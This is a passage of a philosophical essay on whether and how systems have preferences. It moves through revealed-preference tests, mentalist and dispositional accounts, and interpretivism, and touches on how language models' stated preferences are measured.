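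Adding more blocks makes the coin easier to expose, but not the arm, which always takes the block on the left. If the experimenter works from a list and always puts the block nearer the top on the left, the arm's choices will match her list perfectly, whether she uses ten blocks or a thousand. She can expose it by offering each pair twice, once in each arrangement. The arm will then pick red over green and green over red, which suggests that it is indifferent to colour. She still can't conclude that it has no preferences, because its choices fit a strict preference for left if she describes the options as "left" and "right" instead of by colour.

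Researchers face this difficulty with large language models, AI systems that generate text. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words and fitted utilities to their answers. They offered each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. Larger models' choices were more coherent and contained fewer loops, which the researchers took as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences leading models express can change considerably with the format of the question. A forced choice also gives a model no way to report that it has no preference. Having few loops is good evidence that large models don't answer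 at random. But picking an outcome on a questionnaire doesn't bring it about, so a model's answers reveal a preference between outcomes only if it would make the same choices when they had those consequences.

### Testing the test

Shoppers choose from a whole line of affordable bundles instead of a pair, so their possible patterns of choice can't be counted. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced a method that economists still use. It simulates shoppers who are equally likely to pick any point on each budget line, and finds the proportion who violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). This proportion is the test's power. If few random shoppers would violate GARP, a real shopper's choices satisfying it are only weak evidence of consistent preferences.

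Andreoni and colleagues applied the method to two experiments. In the first, participants divided money between themselves and a partner, and the cost of giving varied. In the second, they chose between gambles, giving up some of the prize for a better chance of winning.

| | Random choosers who violated GARP | Participants who violated GARP |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 75% | 9% |
| Choosing gambles | 91% | 44% |

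Most participants in the first experiment were clearly not choosing at random, although one random chooser in four would have passed the consistency test. The second experiment used more budget lines, which made it harder to pass by luck, and it found far more inconsistency among real people.

A single violation fails the test, so economists also measure how costly the violations are. One index gives, roughly, the share of a person's budget that their inconsistencies don't waste. In the first experiment, random choosers scored 0.88 on average and participants scored 0.998. In the second, random choosers scored 0.82 and participants scored 0.98. The people who violated GARP in the gambling experiment were therefore usually much closer to maximising some utility than a random chooser was. Echenique, Lee and Shum, whose work Andreoni and colleagues discuss, found that people's supermarket purchases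 often violate WARP, but that these violations cost them little. If having preferences required perfect consistency, many shoppers wouldn't have any, so a defender of the revealed-preference view has good reason to allow approximate fits.

The power of a test depends heavily on the budgets. If a shopper's income rises while relative prices stay the same, each new budget line lies entirely outside the last. She could not have afforded any of the later bundles on an earlier budget, so her choices cannot violate GARP. Household spending surveys often come close to this case, since incomes grow over the years and relative prices are fairly stable. Even when two budget lines cross, a violation requires choices on particular stretches of both lines. Andreoni and colleagues describe one such design in which only about 12% of random choosers would be inconsistent.

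They also object that Bronars's simulated shoppers don't behave like any real population. Real people might all choose far from the point where the lines cross, and then the test would be unlikely to detect inconsistent choices, even if it easily detected them in random choosers. They instead build artificial participants by drawing at random from the choices that real participants made on each budget line. For the same pair of lines, the test's power can then be 25% or zero, depending on where people chose.

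None of these calculations addresses the mechanical arm. A jammed vending machine that spends its whole budget on the first good, whatever the prices, would pass every GARP test with a perfect score, because its purchases maximise the amount of that good. Bronars's method measures how well a test detects random choice, and this machine's choices are the opposite of random. Consistency doesn't require much clarity of mind either. Andreoni and colleagues mention experiments in which very drunk participants and the residents of a psychiatric hospital mostly chose consistently.

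### Becker's households

A group can look as if it has preferences even when its members choose at random. Demand for a good generally falls when its price rises, and the standard explanation is that households maximise utility. In *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, a Spanish translation of his 1962 article on irrational behaviour, the economist Gary Becker showed that the limits on what households can afford would produce the same pattern even if households acted on impulse or out of habit.

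Suppose an impulsive household picks a point on its budget line at random. It has 100 to spend on two goods, X and Y, which each cost 1. It is equally likely to buy any amount of X from 0 to 100, so it buys 50 on average. If the price of X rises to 2, it can buy at most 50, and the average falls to 25. A household that picks again at random after the price rise has a one in four chance of buying more X than before. But across thousands of households, the average will be very close to 50 at the lower price and 25 at the higher one.

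The price increase also makes the households poorer. To remove this effect, Becker gives them enough extra income to afford the old average purchase of 50 of each good, which now costs 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150. They then buy 37.5 of X and 75 of Y on average, so they still move away from the good that became more expensive.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, showed that the die needn't even be fair. Let α be the share of income I that a household happens to spend on X. If α has an average of ᾱ and the price of X is p, average purchases of X are

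ᾱI / p.

Average demand for X falls as p rises, unless nobody ever buys any X. It is also exactly what a single household would buy if it maximised a Cobb–Douglas utility function, a standard formula under which a household spends a fixed share of its income on each good. Average demand therefore satisfies WARP, and an economist who saw only the averages could write down a utility function that fits them, even though no actual household maximises it.

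Inert households buy what they bought before whenever they can. Suppose they start at random points on the original budget line, and then the price of X rises to 3 and their income rises to 200, which is enough for the old average purchase. Households that were buying 50 or less of X can still afford their usual bundle, so they don't change. The rest, who were buying 75 on average, have to choose a new bundle. Nobody can now buy more than 200 ÷ 3, or about 67, so their average must fall whatever rule they use. The average for all households therefore falls too.

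Becker concluded that economic theory is much more compatible with irrational behaviour than people had suspected, and that one can defend its theorems without defending the rationality of individuals. Israel Kirzner disputed how much rationality Becker had removed. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, summarises part of Kirzner's reply, that Becker still assumed households take prices as given. This assumption may matter for explaining how a market arrives at its prices, but it doesn't help show that Becker's households have preferences, since a household that chose by rolling a die could also take prices as given.

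A defender of revealed preference could reply that the view applies to one chooser at a time, and that a single impulsive household would soon fail a consistency test. That is right, but the observer has to know what counts as one chooser. A person's choices might be the combined output of many simpler processes, and the person's consistency doesn't show that any of those processes ranks anything.

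### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people with perfectly sensible preferences can fail the consistency tests that systems without preferences can pass. He questioned the link between choice and preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

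The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket containing a single apple. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. This violates property α, because adding the orange changes her choice between the apple and nothing. But her choices don't look inconsistent once we know that she doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit.

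In the other example, a man visits a friend and stays for tea instead of going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the man leaves at once. He didn't want the cocaine, so adding it to the menu shouldn't have affected his choice between tea and home. It did because the offer changed what he believed about his friend. An observer who ignores his beliefs will record a violation of WARP, although the man may have wanted the same things throughout.

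A revealed-preference theorist can reply by describing the options more carefully. Taking the last apple differs from taking an apple when other fruit is left, and tea with a friend differs from tea with a drug user. With these distinctions, both people's choices fit a ranking. But as with Maurice's travel plans, the observer needs to know what Erna cares about to tell which distinctions to allow.

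Perhaps she could learn this from more choices. In *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, Dekel and Lipman (2009) accept that economists can fit any data if nothing limits how they describe the options or choose the utility function. An economist could trivially explain why a man buys insurance by saying that he likes buying it. Saying that he dislikes risk is better because it also predicts how he will invest. A model that needs a new adjustment for every observation is unlikely to predict the next one. By this standard, distinguishing the last apple from other apples is worthwhile if it predicts that Erna will also leave the last biscuit. Distinguishing apples at 8:01 from apples at 8:02 probably predicts nothing.

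This is a sensible way to choose between descriptions, and it relies only on behaviour, but it considerably weakens the original view that Erna's preferences are simply her choices. The same choices fit several rankings, and the observer picks one because it is simpler and predicts more. Some preferences also concern things nobody can choose, such as winning a lottery instead of losing it. Asking people about these preferences helps only if, as with the fruit swapper, their answers report preferences they already have.

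### Thoma's defence

Thoma defends the revealed-preference view. She thinks economists are right to leave the mental causes of choice unspecified, though she doesn't claim that minds are irrelevant. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. Decision theory has also proved useful for studying rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preferences are patterns of choice, the same theory can describe all of them.

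Thoma argues mainly against philosophers who regard the preferences in decision theory as mental states, such as Daniel Hausman, who treats a preference as an overall comparative judgement. We ordinarily explain why someone picked up a mug by saying that she wanted coffee. This desire is coarse-grained, since it doesn't specify the time or the weather. Decision theorists, however, need fine-grained alternatives to keep choices consistent. They might have to attribute to her a preference for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have mental states this detailed when they reach for a mug, even if they act for a reason. She would treat the detailed preference as a summary of the person's choices, and use it to infer the simpler desires that explain the behaviour.

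Her one concession to Sen's side is that the description of the options must fit what the chooser believes or perceives about them, because otherwise a change of belief will look like inconsistency. This deals with the visitor who left when he was offered cocaine. It's less clear that it deals with Erna, who presumably noticed both the apple's colour and that it was the last one. Her beliefs alone don't determine which of these facts should count as a difference between options.

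Thoma's defence is persuasive as advice about how to use decision theory. An economist predicting coffee sales doesn't need to know what went on in each customer's head. But the defence doesn't show that wanting something is only a pattern of choices. On her account, the coarse desires that explain behaviour are real mental states, and the patterns are partly evidence for them. Someone who asks whether a robot wants anything is asking about states like these, and the pattern of its choices is only the first evidence to consider.

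### The rock and the twitching agent

On the revealed-preference view, a rock on a hillside has preferences only if it chooses. If an option counts as available only when the system could select it, the rock has just one option, and taking it reveals no preference. An observer might instead count every place the rock could physically end up. She could then set a round rock on a board whose ends are at different heights and watch it roll to the lower end. If she repeats this for every pair of ten heights, the rock's 45 "choices" will fit a ranking from lowest to highest, with no loops. The rock will also still roll to the lower end when she swaps left and right, the test that exposed the mechanical arm.

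Thoma's version requires the system to respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its options. Most people would say that a rock registers nothing, but it does respond to the slope. The observer would have to explain why this response doesn't count as registering, and she can't do so by pointing to the rock's consistency.

If we treat the movements of an agent that twitches at random as choices and offer it the same pairs of movements repeatedly, it will almost certainly contradict itself, so it has no strict preferences among them. A man whose arm always jerks left is a harder case, because his movements are perfectly consistent. No matter how much money we offered him to keep his arm still, it would jerk, so by the definition he prefers the jerk to all the money in the world. A defender of the view can reply that he didn't choose to jerk his arm, but this reply requires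 an account of what makes a movement a choice, which can't be drawn from the pattern of his movements alone.

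## Preference as an inner state

A choice differs from a mere movement in its cause. Ann reaches for the cup on the left because she ranks tea above coffee and believes that this cup holds the tea. If she thought it held coffee, she would reach for the other one. An involuntary jerk of the arm does not depend on the person's rankings or beliefs. Mentalism is the view that a preference is an inner state that combines with beliefs to cause a person's choices, and so explains them.

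Francesco Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019) gives an example of why preferences can't just be choices. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences, and if Tony learned that Vesuvio was open, he would go there. An observer can infer what Tony prefers from his choice only if she knows what he believes, and she can infer what he believes only if she knows what he prefers. She could ask him, but his answer shows what he believes only if he wants to tell the truth.

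### A total ranking

Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) defends the definition of preferences in its title, which adds "total" to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition. He stresses that a person ranks the alternatives as she understands them, mistakes included. Calling this ranking an evaluation means only that it influences her choices, and implies nothing about where it came from or whether it is sensible. A preference is total because it includes everything that influences her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

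Hausman accepts that this last requirement revises the everyday notion of preference. In ordinary speech, we might say that a woman kept a promise although she preferred to stay at home. On his definition, she preferred to keep the promise, because her ranking already includes her sense of duty. The advantage is that an economist who knows someone's preferences, beliefs and constraints can predict what that person will do, except when the person is indifferent.

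The philosopher Erik Angner objected that nobody compares alternatives so exhaustively before choosing. Hausman replies that a ranking can be total, rather than partial like a ranking by enjoyment alone, without being careful. It can rest on a whim, and the person may abandon it as soon as they think about it. He agrees that nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of everything. Economists assume one as an approximation, which can be good when someone is choosing from a shortlist of cars.

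Hausman also answers Thoma, who had argued that people have no mental states as finely detailed as the preferences in decision theory. He replies that patterns of choice are no more detailed, so both sides have to idealise. An economist could watch Thoma choose between coffee and tea for weeks and still be surprised when she drinks tea because of a sore throat. Choices alone also cannot explain how people vote, because voters act on a preference about who wins, and no single voter chooses the winner.

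Hausman's best argument concerns hypothetical choices. Suppose a man has never had to choose between toast and bran flakes, but would take the toast. If this is already true of him, he must be in some condition that would lead him to take the toast if he believed he had the choice. Hausman regards such a condition, which depends on belief, as a mental preference. Thoma could accept that the man is in this condition but deny that it has to be any particular sort of mental state.

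### One preference, several mechanisms

Guala takes roughly that position and holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. A system has a disposition if its causal properties make it do a certain thing in certain circumstances, as salt dissolves in water. We can know that salt is soluble without knowing the chemistry, and different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. Suppose pepperoni pizza once made Tony ill. The next time someone offers it, he refuses because his stomach turns. The time after that, he feels fine but refuses because he remembers the illness. The third time, he refuses out of habit. Guala thinks it is correct to say each time that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

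The mechanism need not even be psychological. Guala imagines a university committee whose three members rank the candidates for a job as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

A three-member committee must hold a majority vote on each pair of candidates. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences form a loop, although no member's do. A car buyer could end up with the same kind of loop if she compares cars two at a time and always picks the one that is better on more of three criteria: comfort, speed and price. She uses this shortcut to save effort, so a psychologist might help her, whereas only a change in the voting rules would help the committee.

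Guala's test for a preference is whether behaviour changes systematically with costs and benefits. Laboratory mice will work harder for some kinds of water than for others, and hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. If someone took cocaine in the same amounts whatever it cost him, his habit would fall outside the theory of choice. (Guala notes that even addicts are rarely so unresponsive.)

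Hausman concedes that committees, other animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, and that his own mentalist account covers only human preferences. Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, so they would call all these dispositions mental. Guala doubts that this label would help scientists, since no single theory explains how people, crabs and committees work.

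### The man who turns on radios

Both accounts rely on the premise that a state is a preference if it combines with beliefs to produce choices. In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn cast doubt on this premise by describing a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in a radio being on.

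The man in Quinn's example who turns on radios doesn't do so by reflex, because his behaviour depends on what he believes. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, suppose that he would enter a room if he believed there were radios inside, but not if he believed they would explode. Quinn was sure that the man's state gives him no reason to turn on radios, but left open whether that state is a desire.

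Smithies and Weiss argue that the man doesn't desire to turn on radios, because he has no reason to. On their view, a basic desire, one that a person doesn't hold for the sake of anything else, always provides some reason to act. They think he lacks any tendency to feel attracted to the prospect. Quinn had suggested that he lacks the thought that something good will come of it, but a hungry animal has a reason to look for food without having any beliefs about what is good. The philosopher Michael Smith suggested that the man lacks any tendency to like the result. Smithies and Weiss reply that people can want things they won't enjoy, such as a retirement that turns out to be boring.

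Their argument depends on the premise that every basic desire provides a reason. They accept that even a man with a yen to drink a can of paint has a reason to drink it, though he has a much stronger reason not to. Anyone who finds this implausible can say instead that the radio man has a pointless preference. This follows naturally from Hausman's definition, since the man has a ranking that influences his choices.

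I think the best reply to Quinn is to separate two uses of the word "preference". To predict what the man will do, we only need to know that he ranks radios being on above radios being off. But if satisfying preferences is valuable in itself, as some moral philosophers hold, it matters that he gets nothing he cares about when another radio comes on. Requiring feelings would also mean that committees have no preferences, and neither does any robot or animal that feels nothing, however flexibly it pursues its ends.

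### Rules and tables

The radio man adjusts what he does to what he believes, but the robot in Yvain's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) does not. It rolls forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at whatever looks blue enough. Anyone watching would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue, yet it fires uselessly at a blue hologram and ignores the grey projector casting it. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, it shoots yellow things and makes no attempt to remove the lens. Adding a module with human-level intelligence and a perfect understanding of holograms doesn't change its behaviour, because the robot still just runs its code.

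This undermines the premise that seemingly goal-directed behaviour must come from a ranking of results. Yvain concludes that the robot executes behaviours and doesn't maximise anything. Any goal belonged to the people who built it. A mentalist can agree, since the robot is a counterexample only to inferring preferences from behaviour. Guala's test leads to the same conclusion, because no penalty would stop the robot from firing.

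In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. A mentalist would say this robot has a preference, but it is unclear what the preference is about, since the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. Other commenters disagreed over whether the robot wants fewer blue cells according to its model or only wants to see less blue, in which case it might shoot out its own camera.

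A much more capable machine creates a problem for Guala's test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a computer that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. It replies by looking up the conversation so far and giving the next line. Block thought that the machine had no intelligence, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. We can imagine a similar machine that stores what a sensible tea drinker would do after every possible history. It would buy coffee when tea became too expensive, and would send back a mislabelled cup. It would pass Guala's test without ever comparing tea with coffee.

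One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be impossibly large, like the one for an agent that twitches without a pattern. Any real machine that passes a demanding test must use a more compact method, which is a good reason not to worry about such tables in practice. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle.

A better reply for mentalists is that if Ann stops liking tea, a single change in her alters what she does in cafés, in shops and at her friends' houses. Someone would have to rewrite a vast number of separate entries to change the machine's behaviour in the same way. No single state inside it guides its choices across all these situations, as Ann's preference guides hers. Guala could accept that the machine has preferences with an unusual mechanism, or he could require a particular kind of mechanism, which would bring him closer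 to mentalism.

A table can contain preferences, however, if its entries are values instead of actions. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett defines preferences as states that rank an organism's available actions, given what it detects about the world and itself. He takes his model from reinforcement learning. Suppose a thirsty animal assigns a value of 6 to drinking from a pool and 4 to eating, so it drinks. The water is foul and is worth only 2, an error of 2 − 6 = −4. If the animal corrects half of each error, the value of drinking falls to 4, then to 3 after another foul drink, and the animal eats instead. The animal chooses by comparing the values itself, and a worse outcome than expected changes its choice by changing the ranking.

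### Wanting without being able to act

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground. They think, feel and care deeply about the local weather, but they can't act and have no disposition to behave in any way. If a Weather Watcher can prefer rain to sunshine, then not every preference is a disposition to act.

Strawson held that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions can't include turning it into an agent. On this view, the Watchers aren't disposed to try to make it rain just because they would try if they had limbs and knew how. Milligan illustrates the reason for this rule in *Whimsical Desires* (2007). A man may be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, but a pile of the chemicals in his body isn't, even though it would applaud if someone arranged it into a copy of him. Without Strawson's rule, we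 would have to credit inanimate objects with dispositions to laugh, dance and do mathematics. A paralysed person is different, because she is already an agent and may try to move and fail.

Milligan also supports Strawson with a more ordinary case. A man's friend has written a paper proposing a theory about the composition of a substance on a distant planet. The man wants the theory to be true out of friendship, although he can do nothing to make it true and has no other interest in the planet. One could object that he would act if he believed acting would help. Milligan answers that this describes a disposition the man would acquire if his beliefs changed, not one he has now. By the objection's reasoning, Gandhi would have had a disposition to commit murder, since he might have done so if he had come to believe murder was desirable. Some of Strawson's critics regard the distinction between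 having a disposition and being ready to acquire one as a quibble.

Even if they are right, something in the Watcher must explain why it would use its new limbs to bring rain rather than sunshine. The Weather Watchers are therefore a greater problem for views that identify preferences with dispositions to choose than for the view that preferences are inner states. Hausman can say that people choose what they most prefer among the options they know they have. The Watchers meet this condition trivially because they never have any options, but they would also meet it if they preferred sunshine. To say which they prefer, Hausman would need to appeal to some other effect of the preference, such as disappointment when the clouds clear. Smithies and Weiss already appeal to effects of this kind, namely feelings of attraction and aversion.

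### Believing without preferring

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined the opposite kind of creature in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). Their Zen monk looks out over a valley and has beliefs about the mountains around him, but he is indifferent among all things and so has no interest in betting. The example challenges the idea, going back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that how strongly we believe something is a matter of how far we are prepared to act on it. It is also a problem for the mentalist premise that we can define beliefs and preferences by the way they jointly cause choices, because the monk has beliefs but no preferences for them to combine with.

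Elliott writes in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019) that many philosophers think cases like this show that we can't tie beliefs closely to preferences. Such a mind is possible, but Spurrett thinks it is very unlikely to evolve, because building a model of the world uses an animal's resources and helps the animal only if the model affects what it does. Preferences without such a model are more plausible, since the animal at the pool ranks its actions without one.

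### A madman, a Martian and other abnormal cases

David Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) offers a way to deal with individuals like the monk. Lewis thought that pain is whatever state plays a certain role, which is roughly to be caused by injury and to make us try to get rid of it. He then imagined a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain turns his mind to mathematics, and he has no wish to stop it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as we do, but has fluid-filled cavities in his feet where we have nerves. He wanted to say that both are in pain, although the madman's state doesn't play the usual role and the Martian's is physically different from ours.

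Lewis's solution was to look at the individual's kind. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that usually plays the role of pain in human beings, and the Martian is in pain because his state plays that role in Martians. Lewis chose the relevant population by weighing whether the individual belongs to it, whether he is typical of it, and whether it is a natural kind, such as a species. If someone were mad, alien and the only one of his kind, nothing would settle whether he was in pain, and Lewis could only deny that such a case is possible.

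The solution carries over fairly well to individuals whose states have lost their usual effects. The monk's beliefs are beliefs because in other humans such states combine with preferences to guide action. A paralysed woman can prefer water to juice because she is in a state that usually makes people reach for the water. The solution doesn't help with the Weather Watchers, since no member of their species can act. If their brains were enough like ours, we could compare them with humans, but Strawson's example doesn't require their brains to be like ours.

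Preference is also harder to treat this way than pain. Lewis needed only one type of state that most humans share, but people have countless preferences, many of which are unique to them. Perhaps nobody else has ever been in the radio man's state. To say what he prefers, we would need to know how human brains encode preferences in general, so that we could read an unfamiliar one.

### Desire as reward

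If preferences are whatever states play a certain role in humans, we should be able to find out what those states are. Timothy Schroeder made one proposal in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Desires usually move us to act, give us pleasure when we satisfy them, and drive learning from rewards. Schroeder holds that the connection with reward makes something a desire, while action and pleasure are typical effects. On this view, desiring an outcome for its own sake consists in having a mental representation of it that contributes to the brain's reward signal.

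In humans, the signal depends largely on dopamine. Spurrett describes a 1997 paper in which Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that dopamine neurons' activity tracks errors in predicting reward. Their activity did not change when an expected reward arrived, but the neurons responded strongly to an unexpected sign that a reward was coming. The signal can't be the desire, because Ann still wants her tea when it arrives exactly as expected. Schroeder identifies the desire with the standing link between representing the tea and producing the signal.

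The theory gives definite answers in several of the difficult cases. A Weather Watcher desires rain if representing rain contributes to a reward signal, even though it can't act. The radio man desires that radios be on only if representing them as on has that effect. Otherwise, something else causes his behavior. Comparing how strongly two representations contribute to the signal could also give the ranking that a preference requires.

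The main objection is that desires seem to cause learning rather than consist in it. A woman who lost all capacity for reward learning after a brain injury might still long to see her daughter and set off to visit her. Schroeder's theory implies that she would have no desire to see her daughter, which is hard to believe. A defender could answer that we can also imagine water that isn't H2O, which tells us little about water. But chemists had good evidence that one substance explains how water behaves. If longing and planning can continue without reward learning, then reward learning doesn't explain them in the same way. On Lewis's approach, the woman could still have the desire, since she may still be in the state that is linked to reward in other people.

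### What the rock and the twitching agent lack

On the inner-state view, the rock on the hillside has no preferences, because nothing inside it ranks alternatives or combines with beliefs. It has dispositions, since it responds to the slope, but they don't depend on information that could be wrong. Tony, by contrast, can go to the wrong restaurant because he is mistaken about which one is open. Nor does the rock have a preference because it would sit still if it could choose, since a rock that could choose would already be an agent.

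The rock has no preferences on Lewis's approach either. Its kind might be granite, boulders or solid objects, but no state typically plays the role of a preference in any of these kinds. Someone could invent a kind that contains this rock and a million robots in which being at 20°C plays that role. The rock would then count as having a preference whenever it was at 20°C. The requirement that a kind be natural rules this out, and without it almost anything could have almost any preference.

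The twitching man may prefer many things, including keeping his arm still, but his preferences don't cause his twitches. If Hausman's total ranking included everything that influences what a person does apart from beliefs and constraints, it would include the fault in the man's nerves. But Hausman also describes a total ranking as covering the considerations that a person finds relevant, and the fault isn't one of those. This answer works for an imagined man whose movements are wholly involuntary, but whether it fits real people with tics depends on clinical evidence about what they experience.

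A robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors has no preference for its twitches. Another robot might make the same movements because it assigns a value to every possible sequence of twitches and carries out the highest-valued one. It would prefer those twitches, at least in the thin sense in which the radio man prefers radios to be on. To tell the two robots apart, an observer would have to open them up or change the circumstances and see whether their movements change.

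## Preference as the best interpretation of a system

Suppose an observer opens up the two twitching robots and finds a random number generator in one and a table of values in the other. She still needs a reason to say that the table gives the second robot a preference for its twitches. Interpretivists offer a general one, which is that a system has whatever preferences the best overall interpretation of it assigns, where an interpretation assigns beliefs and preferences together. Unlike revealed-preference theorists, they can draw on a system's insides as well as its choices, but they don't require a separate inner state behind each preference. They do need to explain what makes one interpretation better than another.

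### Interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asks how we could work out what a man named Karl believes and wants from the physical facts about him. We may use all of these facts, including his surroundings, his ancestry and what he would have done if his life had gone differently, but no fact that mentions minds. Elliott (2021) thinks Lewis's approach is basically right and reconstructs it in detail in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*.

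An interpretation pairs each of Karl's physical states with a complete set of beliefs and desires. It fits if those states cause one another, and cause behaviour, in the way common-sense psychology leads us to expect. Lewis thought this psychology amounts roughly to decision theory, in which people believe things to various degrees, revise those degrees when they see something new, and do whatever has the highest expected utility given their own beliefs and desires. Suppose we pair one of Karl's brain states with wanting a drink and believing the kitchen tap works. That state should typically send a person to the kitchen. If Karl then sees that the tap is dry, he should pass into a state we have paired with believing it doesn't work.

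As with the madman's pain, Lewis looked at what a state typically does rather than what it does in Karl. The interpretation that fits best counts as correct, even if the fit is imperfect. If several interpretations tie, nothing settles which of them is true of him.

Lewis argued that fit alone would leave a great many ties. Elliott illustrates this with three possibilities that Karl can neither influence nor tell apart by anything he will ever see. Let them be that the pebbles on some unreachable planet are red, green or blue. Here are two interpretations of Karl:

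| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation: probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| First interpretation: utility | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Second interpretation: probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second interpretation: utility | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The three probabilities add up to 0.6 in both interpretations, and the interpretations agree about everything else. In the first, the expected utility if the pebbles are one of these colours is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) ÷ 0.6 = 7. In the second, it is (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) ÷ 0.6, which is also 7. Nothing Karl does or sees can distinguish the three colours, so both interpretations predict the same behaviour after any experience he might have. But in the first he thinks blue is the most likely of the three and hopes for it, while in the second he is certain that the pebbles aren't blue and would like blue least.

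Lewis's remedy was charity. Among interpretations that fit equally well, we should choose the one that gives Karl attitudes we would consider reasonable for somebody who had lived his life. As Elliott notes, Lewis said very little about what this requires. Charity resembles Broome's rule for telling alternatives apart, which failed for the creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays, but it avoids that failure because Lewis used it only to break ties. The creature trades differently on Tuesdays than on Wednesdays, so an interpretation that includes its odd taste fits better than one that leaves it out, and there is no tie to break.

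### The lectern and the Martian

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

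The intentional stance works even on a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern wants to stay where it is, we correctly predict that it stays. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) explain that Dennett answered this objection by requiring that we need the intentional stance to predict the thing's behaviour reliably and in quantity. Physics predicts a lectern at least as well, so we gain nothing by supposing that it wants something.

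This answer raises another objection, because a Martian scientist with enormous computing power could predict people from physics alone and wouldn't need the intentional stance for them either. Karl would then seem to have preferences relative to us but not relative to the Martian.

Dennett replied with a story in which a human listener overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour with his boss and should buy wine on the way. The listener predicts that a car will pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every movement on the route, including the braking at a junction that prevents a crash. It has no idea how the human could get the answer right from so little information, without even knowing about the junction.

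The story shows that the Martian would be missing something real. The prediction would probably have been right even if the route or the wine shop had been different. The pattern behind the prediction exists whether or not anybody uses it. A critic can accept that and still ask whether a thing that fits the pattern really wants anything. An interpretivist thinks there is nothing further to ask once we have found the best interpretation.

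### A blob that follows a ball

McGregor and Chrisley ask when a scientist with no concept of a mind would have good reason to predict a thing's behaviour by attributing something like beliefs and goals to it. In their thought experiment, she studies a blob one centimetre wide. A ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart, within five seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob also ends up directly under that chute within five seconds.

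The scientist wants to know where the blob will be after three seconds. She knows only where it starts, where it ends up and its top speed. Suppose its top speed is 2 centimetres per second and a line on the floor runs halfway between the chutes, 5 centimetres from each. After three seconds, with two seconds left, the blob must be within 4 centimetres of the chute where it will finish, so it must already be on that chute's side of the line.

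She has predicted the blob's movements from their result, as we predict a person's movements from a goal. She could also have predicted them from the angle and speed at which the ball was released. But the slope is so rugged that she would need a long list of release settings with no visible pattern, and saying that the blob ends up under the ball is much simpler. If balls released to the left always came out on the left, she would not need the goal to predict where the blob goes.

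So far, a force pulling the blob towards the ball would explain everything. To bring in something like a belief, McGregor and Chrisley enclose the slope in a lead-lined box that shuts once the ball is rolling. The scientist then switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball to the other chute. If no effect of the magnet can reach the blob, she should expect the blob to go where the ball would have come out without the magnet, and in the story it does. The blob now behaves like Tony, who went to the wrong restaurant because he was mistaken about which one was open. To predict what the blob will do, she has to consider a situation that isn't real.

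McGregor and Chrisley deliberately avoid saying whether the blob itself has beliefs or goals. An interpretivist who wants to attribute them to the blob has to account for the scientist's limitations. If she could tell at a glance where each release would send the ball, attributing a goal to the blob would no longer simplify her predictions, even though the blob had not changed. Whether the blob has preferences would then depend on who is watching it, unless we can measure simplicity independently of the observer.

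### Putting numbers on the best interpretation

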